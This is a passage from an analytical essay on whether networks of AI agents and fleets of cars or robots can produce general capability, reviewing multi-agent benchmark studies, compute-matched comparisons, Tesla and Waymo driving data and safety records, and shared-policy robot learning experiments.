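They also expect specialists to survive for economic reasons. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, and a program called a router can send each task to a suitable model. If a specialist costs a twentieth as much as a frontier model and can handle nine tasks in ten, sending it those tasks cuts the bill by about 85%. But the frontier model could have done all of them, so the network is cheaper without being more capable. General models are getting cheaper too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen between fivefold and thirteenfold a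 year.

Tomašev and colleagues treat tasks that only the group can solve as a sign of patchwork AGI if those tasks span enough fields to count as general. The test also needs to try each agent alone with the group's tools and computing budget. An agent that fails without them might succeed with them, in which case the owner could have got the same result by spending more on one agent.

### A mathematical argument for agents

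Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems of agents are necessary for AGI. They report no experiments and rely on mathematical derivations.

The first concerns a model that has to learn K different tasks. They assume that each task k has its own best setting of the weights, θₖ. A single model has to use one setting θ for everything, which adds an error of roughly

penalty = ½ Σ αₖ (θ − θₖ)ᵀ Hₖ (θ − θₖ)

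Here αₖ is task k's share of the work, and Hₖ measures how sharply the error on that task rises as the weights move away from their best setting for it. The penalty disappears only if every task has the same best setting. The paper calls this the Average Trap.

A large network can often avoid trade-offs between tasks. Many different settings may do equally well on one task, and some of them may also do well on the others. The input usually indicates which task it belongs to, so a model can use some of its connections for French sentences and others for Python programs.

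Their second derivation compares how fast errors fall with the number of training examples, N. They picture all possible inputs as a space with D dimensions, in which each task occupies a surface with only d dimensions. Ignoring constants, they obtain

single model: error ≈ N^(−1/D)

K specialists with a perfect router: error ≈ K × N^(−1/d)

With D = 20, d = 4 and K = 10, the single model's error is 0.50 and the specialists' error is 0.32 after a million examples. After a billion examples, the errors fall to 0.35 and 0.06.

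This gap depends on assuming that the single model must learn the whole space. But in the paper's own description of the world, inputs occur only on the surfaces, so the single model doesn't need to learn the rest either. Even a simple program that compares each new input with the nearest examples would learn at a rate set by d.

The conclusion also weakens if one model can switch between skills. A model with an internal router and separate internal experts fits the second formula as well as a team does. Liao and colleagues accept that mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek's V3, correspond to the routing case in their theory. They answer that agents can also use tools, work through many steps and pass results along in any order. One general model can do the same by calling itself repeatedly with different instructions. The argument still supports specialised parts, but a laboratory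 can train these together in a central run.

The derivations also treat the tasks as almost unrelated, but Liao and colleagues calculate that the penalty shrinks in proportion to how much the tasks share. If 90% is common to all of them, as it might be for office jobs that all need language and common sense, only a tenth of the penalty remains. Liao and colleagues also claim that there is an ideal number of agents, because too few would specialise too little and too many would confuse the router. But in their formula both sources of error rise with the number of agents, K, so as written it favours a single agent, unless dividing the work further also makes each part simpler.

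Genewein and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, describe coordination after AGI, in which agents that are already general form companies or markets and together become superintelligent, meaning more capable than large organisations of people. Matija Franklin worked on both this paper and the patchwork one, and the two are compatible, since agents might combine before or after they become general. But if the agents have to be general first, networks do not explain where general capability comes from. Genewein and colleagues also call the specialisation in today's AI teams "often superficial". Developers typically give copies of one general model different instructions, and the gains often come from the copies working in parallel.

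### When teams help and when they hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without checking them. Centralised teams had a lead agent that assigned and checked the work, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams combined a lead agent with debate. The table gives the average score of single agents on each of six benchmarks, and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

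| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

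On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. By far the largest gain came on Finance Agent, which is close to the example that Tomašev and colleagues chose. One agent could study a company's filings while others studied its operations and news about it, and the lead agent then combined their findings. But single agents with the same tools completed about a third of the tasks, so the capability was not unique to teams.

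Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and made the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work.

Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule was right in 15 of 16 cases on the two benchmarks with the fewest test tasks. However, the statistical effect behind it did not hold up under their strictest check, which accounted for the small number of benchmarks (six). Terminal-Bench also shows that a low single-agent score is not enough for a team to help much. If the rule holds, teams will become less useful for any given task as single models improve. The strongest models in the experiment, including GPT-5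 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old.

Companies have reported larger gains. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divided a search among several agents running Claude Sonnet 4. On the company's internal test, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and concluded that teams worked mainly because they used enough tokens to solve the problem.

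Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, can direct a "swarm" of up to 100 agents. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train the lead agent to decide when to divide a task. On BrowseComp, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as an ordinary single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. But a single agent that cleared its working memory as it filled up scored 74.9%, so most of the gain did not require a swarm. The swarm had a clearer advantage in speed, and Moonshot reported that it finished some work up to 4.5 times faster.

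### Spending the same on one agent

A fair test, set out in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), compares a team of agents with the best single agent on the same total budget. That budget should include writing and reading the messages between agents.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues only partly meets this standard. They matched average reasoning tokens at about 4,800 per attempt. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues describe no firm limit for each task, and that centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for single agents. Kim and colleagues' figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from extra computing, and the losses elsewhere look worse because they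 occurred despite it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates the two effects:

team's gain over one quick answer = gain from extra computing + gain from coordination

To estimate them, he used an earlier experiment covering 14 combinations of models and benchmarks. On average, a single answer from one model was right 67.0% of the time. A vote among five copies' first answers raised accuracy to 74.7%, but after the copies debated the question, it fell to 71.5%. The extra computing therefore added nearly eight percentage points, and the debate reduced that gain by about three.

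The vote also used much less compute. If the question and each answer are equally long, two rounds of debate among five agents use as many tokens as 20 separate answers, because every agent has to read what the others wrote. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting in his own experiment, using the same number of tokens for each, debate scored 1.5 points lower on a difficult multiple-choice exam. He also reviewed nine published studies, in which a team beat one quick answer from a single model in 123 comparisons. In 53 of those, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times.

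Other tests that held computation equal had similar results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave teams and single agents the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. The single agents matched or beat the teams in all three model families tested. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), a team that criticised and refined its answers did worse than a method that generated separate answers and kept the best. On a route-planning problem, the team's routes were 5% to 7% longer.

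These results have a theoretical explanation. If every agent receives the same information, their messages cannot add to it, although discussion may still help them use it better. A team has an advantage when its members know different things. Suppose three agents each hold one secret number and must determine whether the sum is odd. An agent working alone can only guess, but the three can be certain if they share their numbers. Agents don't always use this advantage. In a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi that split the evidence among copies of an open-weight model, the copies did worse after debating than random guessing among the four options. Stronger models would probably do better.

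*AgentFugue* (2026) has the best counterexample. It gave copies of one Qwen model a shared hub where they could post what they had found, and set them 100 BrowseComp questions. Each copy became more accurate as the team grew, up to about five agents, and did fewer searches of its own. The copies started out identical but visited different pages, so each could post information the others lacked. Adding agents probably increased the total compute used, so the result doesn't show whether one agent with the same compute would have done as well.

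### How different the members are

Many teams consist of copies of one centrally trained model, which tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, N agents provide as much independent evidence as

effective agents = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation (ρ) of about 0.70 between copies of one small model. By the formula, five copies are worth 1.3 independent agents and 40 are worth 1.4. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with either five agents or 40. Models from different developers had a ρ of 0.40, probably because they had learned much of the same material. At that level, even an unlimited number of different models would be worth only 2.5 independent ones.

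That small amount of diversity can still be valuable. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that two agents with different models and personas did better than 16 identical ones. Personas also helped on their own, so a developer can get some diversity from a single model by varying its instructions. But when Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models under a lead agent, the teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the strong model. The correlation between models' errors also varies with the task. In *The Interaction Tax*, models from three laboratories made similar errors in route planning but tended to fail on different attempts at designing molecules.

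A company can estimate what more agents would add before paying for them. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a formula, fitted to the results of a small trial, for estimating whether more agents would bring new evidence or the team has reached its limit.

On this evidence, much of a typical team's advantage comes from using more compute, and a smaller and less reliable part comes from differences between its members. Members differ most when their models were trained by separate laboratories. A team of such models therefore depends on several central training runs, and merging the laboratories would remove some of its diversity.

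### Firms and markets

Tomašev and colleagues have a good reply: firms and markets can also do more than any of their members. A research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could, and prices combine information that no trader has in full. People generally attribute a company's abilities to the company as a whole rather than to its best employee.

The comparison is weaker for AI because people have reasons to specialise that models mostly lack. A surgeon trains for years and cannot copy her skill into a lawyer. Genewein and colleagues observe that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. A model can learn surgery and law in the same training run, and its owner can copy it whenever there is more work. Copies might become specialists in the human sense if their work changed their weights, but the agents in these experiments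 had fixed weights.

Networks of agents still have the advantages of parallel work and private information. One firm's agent may have records showing that a factory has spare capacity next week, while another firm's agent has records showing that a customer would pay extra for early delivery. Neither firm would give its records to a laboratory, but their agents could still agree a deal that no outside model would have found. This is probably the strongest argument for networks, because they can use information that a central training run can't reach. However, the network would gain knowledge of particular situations rather than competence at new kinds of work. The agents would still need to understand contracts, production schedules and each other, and most of that understanding would come from the models they run on.

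A network can reach general capability first only if there is also a period when single models have serious gaps that other agents can fill. Single models are improving quickly, and each improvement leaves the network less to add. Some gaps may last, especially where a task depends on private records or special equipment. But if the network's members are copies of one model, the model's owner can often close the remaining gaps by giving a single agent the missing tools and a larger budget.

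## Driving fleets: Tesla and Waymo

The agents in those experiments had fixed weights and learned nothing from working together. By contrast, Tesla and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, have for years each trained a central driving system on what their cars meet on the road. By its own account, Tesla has more than three million cars on American roads, while Waymo has about 4,000, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Despite its smaller fleet, Waymo was the first of the two to offer driverless rides, opening a service to the public in 2020, more than five years before Tesla took the safety monitor out of a robotaxi.

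### What the cars send back

Tesla's customers use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that steers, accelerates and brakes while the owner watches the road and remains responsible. The cars rely on cameras and produce far more video than Tesla could usefully store, so software in the car has to select what to send. Andrej Karpathy, then head of Tesla's AI team, described the process in a 2021 talk. His team wrote 221 triggers, such as the driver braking hard or the system briefly failing to detect an object it had been tracking. When a trigger fired, the car could save about ten seconds of video from all eight cameras. A larger program in the data centre then labelled the position and speed of each object. Labelling is easier afterwards because the program can also use the video of what happened next.

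Tesla trained its network on these clips and sent the new version to customers' cars in "shadow mode", where it made predictions without controlling the car. Engineers used its mistakes to decide which clips to request next. Seven rounds of this produced a million clips. Tesla has since moved to a network that turns video more or less directly into steering and braking, so it can also learn by imitating good drivers. The company has published much less about how it selects clips today.

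Waymo collects more information from each car. Its vehicles carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and they compare what they sense with detailed maps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company adapts one large central model into three "teachers": one that drives, one that simulates traffic and a critic that judges driving. All three are too big for everyday use, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate them and puts the driving student in the car.

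The driver then learns in two loops. In the inner loop, it practises in simulation and receives rewards and penalties. In the outer loop, the critic searches road recordings for poor driving, Waymo generates a better manoeuvre for each case, and the driver trains on it. Waymo tests the new version in simulation before releasing it. If a car cuts across three lanes in front of a Waymo that brakes late, the simulator can repeat the scene with a faster car or a wet road, and the simulated traffic reacts to the Waymo's actions, so one real event can supply hundreds of practice attempts.

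Both companies train their models centrally, and Waymo also uses the results of a separate central training run. Part of its large model is a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, which helps with scenes that are rare on the road, such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. Few cars will have recorded that scene, but a model trained on text and pictures from many sources has already learned that a driver should keep away.

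### The record to December 2026

| Date | Fleet | Total miles | Who was responsible for driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2026 | Waymo | More than 220 million | No human in the car |
| May 2026 | Tesla customers | 10 billion | The owner |
| End of June 2026 | Waymo | 271.3 million | No human in the car |
| Late July 2026 | Tesla robotaxis | 380,000 | No human in the car |
| 3 September 2026 | Tesla robotaxis | More than 1 million | No human in the car |
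| 18 October 2026 | Tesla robotaxis | 3.1 million | No human in the car |
| 2 December 2026 | Tesla robotaxis | More than 10 million | Not disclosed |

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, first suggested that the company needed 6 billion miles to achieve unsupervised driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). In January 2026, after missing his deadline, he raised the estimate to about 10 billion. Customers passed that total in May, when they were adding about 29 million miles a day, but by then he had postponed unsupervised driving in their cars to the end of the year at the earliest. The estimate was too high for a limited service, since Tesla's robotaxis drove their first driverless miles on 22 January, when customers had driven roughly 8 billion miles, judging by the daily figures.

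Tesla did not say whether its latest total includes trips with a safety monitor, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Earlier totals combined monitored and driverless trips. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* (2026), a post by a seller of Tesla accessories, gives 2.4 million paid miles by the middle of the year, when only about 380,000 were driverless. But the new total could be entirely driverless. The driverless total roughly tripled in the 45 days to 18 October, and tripling again over the next 45 days would have brought it to about 9.6 million on 2 December.

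Waymo still drives more driverless miles than Tesla. It added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, or nearly 4 million a week. Tesla's driverless total tripled in 45 days to 3.1 million miles. If that growth was exponential, Tesla was adding about 530,000 miles a week by mid-October, roughly a seventh of Waymo's spring pace.

Waymo has the stronger safety record because it has driven much further. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. It had about three serious-injury crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The human figures come from police reports, adjusted for unreported injury crashes. Critics quoted by Infobae object that the average human drives an older car, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency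 braking.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside study by IIHS, the research institute of American car insurers, supports the general result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that the institute found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes, although Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

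Tesla's first Robotaxi Safety Report, published in October, covers 3.1 million driverless miles with no injuries and no airbag deployments, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. If that estimate is fair, luck is a very unlikely explanation, because the chance of having none would be about one in 9,000. The comparison with Waymo is much less certain. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the expected number would be about two, and the chance of none about one in eight. Tesla's record provides almost no evidence about serious injuries, because even at the human rate in Waymo's cities, fewer than one would be expected in 3.1 million miles.

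These figures are a better guide than the estimates of early 2026, which suggested that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about four times as often as people. Those estimates relied on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, mostly with monitors on board. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reports minor injuries in two of the crashes. Tesla wrote its own report, which leaves out supervised trips. Federal regulators are also examining complaints that its robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools.

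### What a mile is worth

Tesla's customers drive about 50 times as far as Waymo's robotaxis. The next table shows how often each fleet would encounter a rare event, assuming 29 million miles a day for Tesla and 4 million a week for Waymo.

| How rare the event is | Tesla customers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 million miles | About 3 a day | One every two and a half weeks |
| Once in 100 million miles | One every three or four days | Two a year |
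| Once in a billion miles | One every five weeks | One every five years |

The best argument for a huge fleet is that it encounters rare events more often. Waymo could wait years for a second example of something that Tesla's customers encounter every month. But an event is useful only if the car flags it as unusual and sends the recording. If Tesla's triggers caught 2% of these events and Waymo kept all of its own, the two companies would collect about the same number.

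When an owner takes over from the software, Tesla learns that something may have been wrong and sees what a person did instead. Millions of customers provide this signal without pay, but it is noisy because people also take over when they are nervous or in a hurry, or want a different lane. Once the person is driving, the recording can't show whether the software would have stopped in time or how it would have recovered from a mistake.

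A driverless car and the people around it have to deal with the consequences of its decisions. If it stops in a junction because it cannot interpret a police officer's signals, Waymo gets a recording of the whole problem, including how other drivers reacted, even if the car has no passenger. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now empty. This is bad for business but much less of a problem for training.

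Supervised miles are a poor measure of the software's safety. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles under Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but that record reflects both the software and an attentive human. The software alone could be much worse. Miles counted as driverless may also involve a human driver. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* explains that Tesla lets remote operators drive its robotaxis, whereas other companies' remote staff typically only advise the software. Tesla has not published how many of its driverless miles involved a remote driver.

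### How much more data helps

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues measured how a driving model improves with scale. They trained 84 models to predict the next 11 seconds of motion for eight road users, usually including the Waymo itself, from the previous five seconds of traffic. Waymo's human safety drivers drove all 5.6 million miles in the data, a distance Tesla's customers together cover in under five hours.

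As with language models, the prediction error fell as a power law in training compute, C, down to a floor. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44. With ten times the compute, Waymo should therefore make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

These exponents suggest that the data from a much larger fleet is hard to use fully. A company with 50 times as much data would need about 7,000 times the compute to make the best use of it (50^(1/0.44)), and its model would be about 270 times larger. It would then have to shrink that model to fit in a car. These numbers are only a rough guide, because they extrapolate far beyond the experiment, which covered little more than a hundredfold range of compute. A company could also train a smaller model on the extra data and accept a smaller gain. Still, the calculation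 shows why 50 times the miles need not produce close to a 50-fold advantage.

Another result is more favourable to fleets. For the same compute, the best driving model had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many miles to see less common situations. They also cite an earlier study of 4 million driving demonstrations in which including more of the rare scenarios brought large gains. A company can include more of them by collecting more miles or by selecting better from the miles it already has.

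The curve was flattening at the largest budgets. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether the models were approaching the limit of how predictable traffic is. They thought it more likely that the dataset was too small and repetitive, or that the models received too little detail about each scene. More cars would help with the dataset but not with the missing detail.

Better prediction did lead to better driving in simulation. The researchers adapted the models to control a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, and the number of failures fell as training compute rose. They counted a run as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so some failures were differences in driving style.

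The study also tested whether a car can learn by watching other road users. The researchers removed the Waymo vehicle's own path from the training data, then tested how well the models predicted that path. Ten miles of observing others improved the predictions as much as two or three miles of the Waymo's own driving. Any car with good sensors can therefore learn from the traffic around it, which partly makes up for a small fleet. The evidence is limited because Waymo's own vehicles recorded all the data.

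### The "false summit"

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) argues that no company can reach full autonomy just by improving a driver-assistance system, an approach it calls a "false summit". It claims that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving, because a human supervisor handles situations that the software would otherwise have to face. Waymo doesn't name Tesla, but the argument is hard to read as aimed at anyone else, and Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* interprets it the same way.

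At the time, Tesla had driven fewer than a million miles without a monitor. Its fleet has grown very quickly since. In late May, Tesla had 42 vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). By 17 November, it had 1,507 and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). The mileage shows that many of Tesla's registered cars are carrying passengers, although registration alone does not mean that a car is.

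Tesla began with driver assistance and has reached driverless service in several cities, with a good safety record so far, which refutes the strongest version of Waymo's claim. A weaker version could still be true. Tesla may need tens of millions of driverless miles to find the problems that its customers' corrections have hidden, and it has only recently begun to collect those miles. Waymo's history also suggests that data from human driving is a good starting point. The company says it once relied heavily on manual driving data, and its scaling study used only such data.

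Tesla's growth is weaker evidence that its data was decisive. Once the software is good enough to run without a monitor, mileage depends mostly on how many cars the company puts on the road, and Tesla is a carmaker. It registered 200 of its two-seat Cybercabs in one day.

### Data, sensors, regulation and caution

Waymo had covered about 20 million miles when it opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Tesla's customers had covered about 400 times as many when its robotaxis first drove without a human monitor. This gap would be very surprising if miles driven were the main factor in making a car able to drive without a human.

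Sensors could explain much of the difference between Tesla and Waymo. Lidar measures the distance to a pedestrian directly, while a camera-only system has to learn to estimate it from pictures, which takes data. No amount of data can recover what a camera fails to capture in thick fog. DSHR's Blog (2026) reports that Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov believes camera-only driving has a ceiling below Waymo's level of safety. Tesla's driverless record is still too short to test that. The same post points out that most Chinese electric cars now come with lidar, so cost is no longer a strong reason to omit it. But if Tesla succeeds with cameras alone, its fleet will probably be part of the reason, because driving without lidar is a harder problem.

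Regulation affects where the driverless miles come from. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) notes that California still requires a monitor in Tesla's robotaxis. About 95% of the driverless miles in Tesla's safety report come from Texas, and the rest from Florida. In Waymo's report, 55% of the miles come from California, including miles on San Francisco's difficult streets. Tesla's total would probably be higher if California let it operate without a monitor, but its crash rate might be higher too.

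Each company also decides how much risk to take. Waymo stopped using freeways in several cities in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites, although *Data* (2026), a newspaper report on its record in Phoenix, found no crashes there related to freeway construction. Tesla's robotaxis stay off highways. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports eight Cybercab crashes, four of them in driverless service at about walking pace or a little faster. The two that caused injuries happened during supervised high-speed tests. With the same software, a company that deploys faster will collect more driverless miles and have more crashes than one that waits, so neither number directly measures how well the system has learned.

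Tesla could separate these effects better than any outsider by training one version of its system on all its clips and another on a tenth of them, then testing both in the same cars on the same roads. Without such a comparison, the record suggests that a large fleet helps, but good sensors, simulation and careful data selection can replace much of it.

### From cars to humanoid robots

Musk claimed in March 2026 that Tesla would probably be the first company to achieve AGI in humanoid form. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. If driving data taught general skills for acting in the physical world, Tesla would start with data that no other robot maker has.

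Some of Tesla's technology has moved from cars to robots. At a company event in 2022, engineers showed Optimus using the same kind of network that the cars used to work out which parts of the space around them were occupied, but said they had to collect new training data for it. Reusing the engineering saves time and money, but there is little evidence here that the cars' driving data was useful to the robot. In 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, showed that the company's video simulator for cars could also generate scenes of Optimus walking through a factory. This is further evidence that one design can serve both machines.

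Driving data probably helps robots most with moving around. A robot crossing a warehouse has to judge distances, predict where people will walk and avoid them, much as a car does. But 10 billion miles of driving provide no data on how hard to grip an object such as an egg. Driving involves only steering, accelerating and braking, mainly to avoid touching anything, while a humanoid has dozens of joints and has to handle objects.

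The transfer that Baniodeh and colleagues measured was limited to traffic. The best evidence for a wider benefit comes from a 2024 experiment in which Jonathan Yang and colleagues trained one policy on data from robot arms and from robots that mostly moved around. The navigation data improved the arms' performance on some tasks. The robots were small research machines, and the arms used wrist cameras, whose view shifts as the arm moves, rather like the view from a moving vehicle. The result makes it plausible that Tesla's driving data could help Optimus a little with manipulation.

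So far, more of the transfer has gone from general models to machines than the reverse. Waymo uses Gemini to understand unusual scenes, and Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated robot on tasks that Anthropic says it was not trained on. Tesla could make a much stronger case by training Optimus with and without the driving data, then testing both versions on household jobs that neither had practised. It does not appear to have published such a test. Even a large improvement would be evidence only of better physical skill, while Musk's claim also requires competence at most of the work people do with language, numbers and each other.

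## Robot fleets that share one policy

Driving data contains little information about gripping, folding or pouring, so developers need another source of experience. They could pool the attempts of many robots that run the same policy. Google tried this in 2016, when Sergey Levine and colleagues had between 6 and 14 robot arms pick objects out of bins for two months. After about 800,000 attempts, a shared network could predict from a camera image whether a movement would successfully grasp an object. The arms' cameras sat at slightly different angles and their grippers had worn differently, so the network could not rely on the quirks of one machine.

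Google's QT-Opt followed in 2018 and used reinforcement learning. Seven robots made about 580,000 attempts in 800 robot-hours, and the policy then grasped unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. It also learned to push crowded objects apart before picking one up. But grasping was still the only skill it learned, and that took months.

Open X-Embodiment (2023) pooled more than a million recordings of 22 types of robot from 21 institutions. A policy trained on the combined data did about 50% better, on average, than the methods small laboratories had developed for their own robots. Laboratories that already had plenty of data benefited only when the model was much larger. Most of the recordings showed people controlling robots, so the project mostly pooled human demonstrations rather than what robots had learned by themselves.

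### From imitation to practice

The recent fleet experiments start with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually build one by taking a model already trained on images and text from the internet and training it further on robot demonstrations. Several of the experiments below use π0 or π0.5, two such models from the company Physical Intelligence.

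A robot that only imitates has trouble recovering from its own mistakes, because a skilled demonstrator rarely makes them. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence added practice. A robot attempts a task, and a person records whether it succeeded and may take over to correct it. A second network, called a value function, learns to estimate how close the robot is to finishing. If the estimate drops when a shirt slips from the gripper, nobody has to mark that moment as a mistake. The policy then trains on both good and bad actions, with a label showing which were better than expected. When the robot goes back to work, the developers set the label to "better".

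On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. But the company first pretrained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then specialised it separately for each task.

In *SOP*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on several tasks at once and sent updates to the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. After three hours, a fleet of four reached a success rate of 92.5%, compared with 80.5% for one robot. They call the scaling near-linear, meaning that four robots reach a given success rate in about a quarter of the time. It does not mean that each extra robot raises the success rate equally.

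Wang and colleagues added reinforcement learning to this system in the AGIBOT experiment, in which 16 robots send data to one central learner. A person can intervene during an attempt, and the recording typically reaches the learner in 41 seconds. New attempts make up about half of the training data. The learner's value function works backwards from the result. It gives a high value to a moment just before success, then to the moments that tend to lead there, until the estimates cover several minutes of tea-making. The policy shifts towards movements with higher values, and the robots receive an update every 50 training steps.

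The value function predicts a range of outcomes for each situation. A single average could hide a movement that usually fails but works well in certain conditions. When Wang and colleagues replaced the range with a single estimate, the score on the four longest tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

The headline figure of 95% also needs care because it averages two kinds of score. On the four grocery tasks, each attempt either succeeded or failed. On tea, juice, cocktails and shoe-packing, evaluators scored each step separately and gave half marks for a small flaw or a successful retry. Scores on these tasks averaged 0.91. If a task had six steps and each succeeded independently 91% of the time, a robot would complete all six only 57% of the time. The true rate could be higher, since robots lost some marks on steps they completed.

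Before the fleet started practising, the policy had trained on 652.5 hours of recordings for these tasks. About half were demonstrations. The rest included 128 hours of attempts by earlier policies and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. Imitating the demonstrations gave an average score of 0.76, and reinforcement learning on all the recordings raised it to 0.88. The fleet then practised for four hours, which added about 60 robot-hours of data and raised the score to 0.95. This closed more than half of the remaining gap to a perfect score with less than a tenth as much data as the earlier recordings, which supports the case for on-policy data.

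How the learner used the data also mattered. A comparison policy that mainly imitated successful attempts and human corrections reached only 0.85 with about 60 hours of fleet data. It had started from the weaker 0.76 policy, so the comparison isn't perfect.

During the fleet stage, Wang and colleagues updated only the part of the policy that produces movements and kept its vision and language network fixed. This limits what the fleet could have added to general capability. The robots could become better at handling a teapot, but their experience could not change the network that recognised the teapot or interpreted the request.

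### Ninety-six robots with fewer teachers

Human corrections become harder to provide as a fleet grows, because one person can supervise only so many robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let up to 96 AGIBOT robots supply their own examples. People no longer showed the robots what to do, but they still labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table.

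The robots put their successful attempts into a shared pool. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of its camera images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt. It searches the pool for the ten successful attempts with the most similar passages, adds about a second on either side of each passage, and trains the policy on those movements more often. If a robot fails to insert a charger into a socket, for example, the policy gets more practice imitating other robots that inserted it correctly, but it never imitates the failed movements.

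With 16 robots packing phones, the full method, which includes this selection, succeeded 86.7% of the time. Sampling all successful attempts equally gave 64.2%, worse than the policy's 79.2% before the robots began practising. The selection therefore added 22.5 percentage points, about twice the gain from expanding the fleet from 16 to 96 robots.

People had already taught the robots a great deal before the fleet began to learn from its own movements. The next table separates the stages of this experiment and of Wang and colleagues' experiment.

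| Work | After imitating demonstrations | Before the final fleet stage | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight grocery, drink and packing tasks, 16 robots | 76% | 88% | 95% |
| Packing phones, 96 robots | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% |
| Average of five tasks, 16 to 96 robots | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% |

In the last two rows, the middle column includes human corrections collected on several robots. For phone packing, these came from 978 successful attempts, during which people controlled the robot for 58% of the recorded time. Human teaching therefore accounts for most of the rise from 1.7% to 98.3%, while the robots' own practice eliminated most of the remaining failures. That practice may be worth more to a factory, because a machine that spoils one box in five needs constant attention, while one person could probably look after several machines that each spoil one in sixty.

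The final policy also beat people who controlled the same robots remotely. The six operators packed the phone correctly 75% of the time on average, though two of them managed 95%. People would presumably do much better with their own hands.

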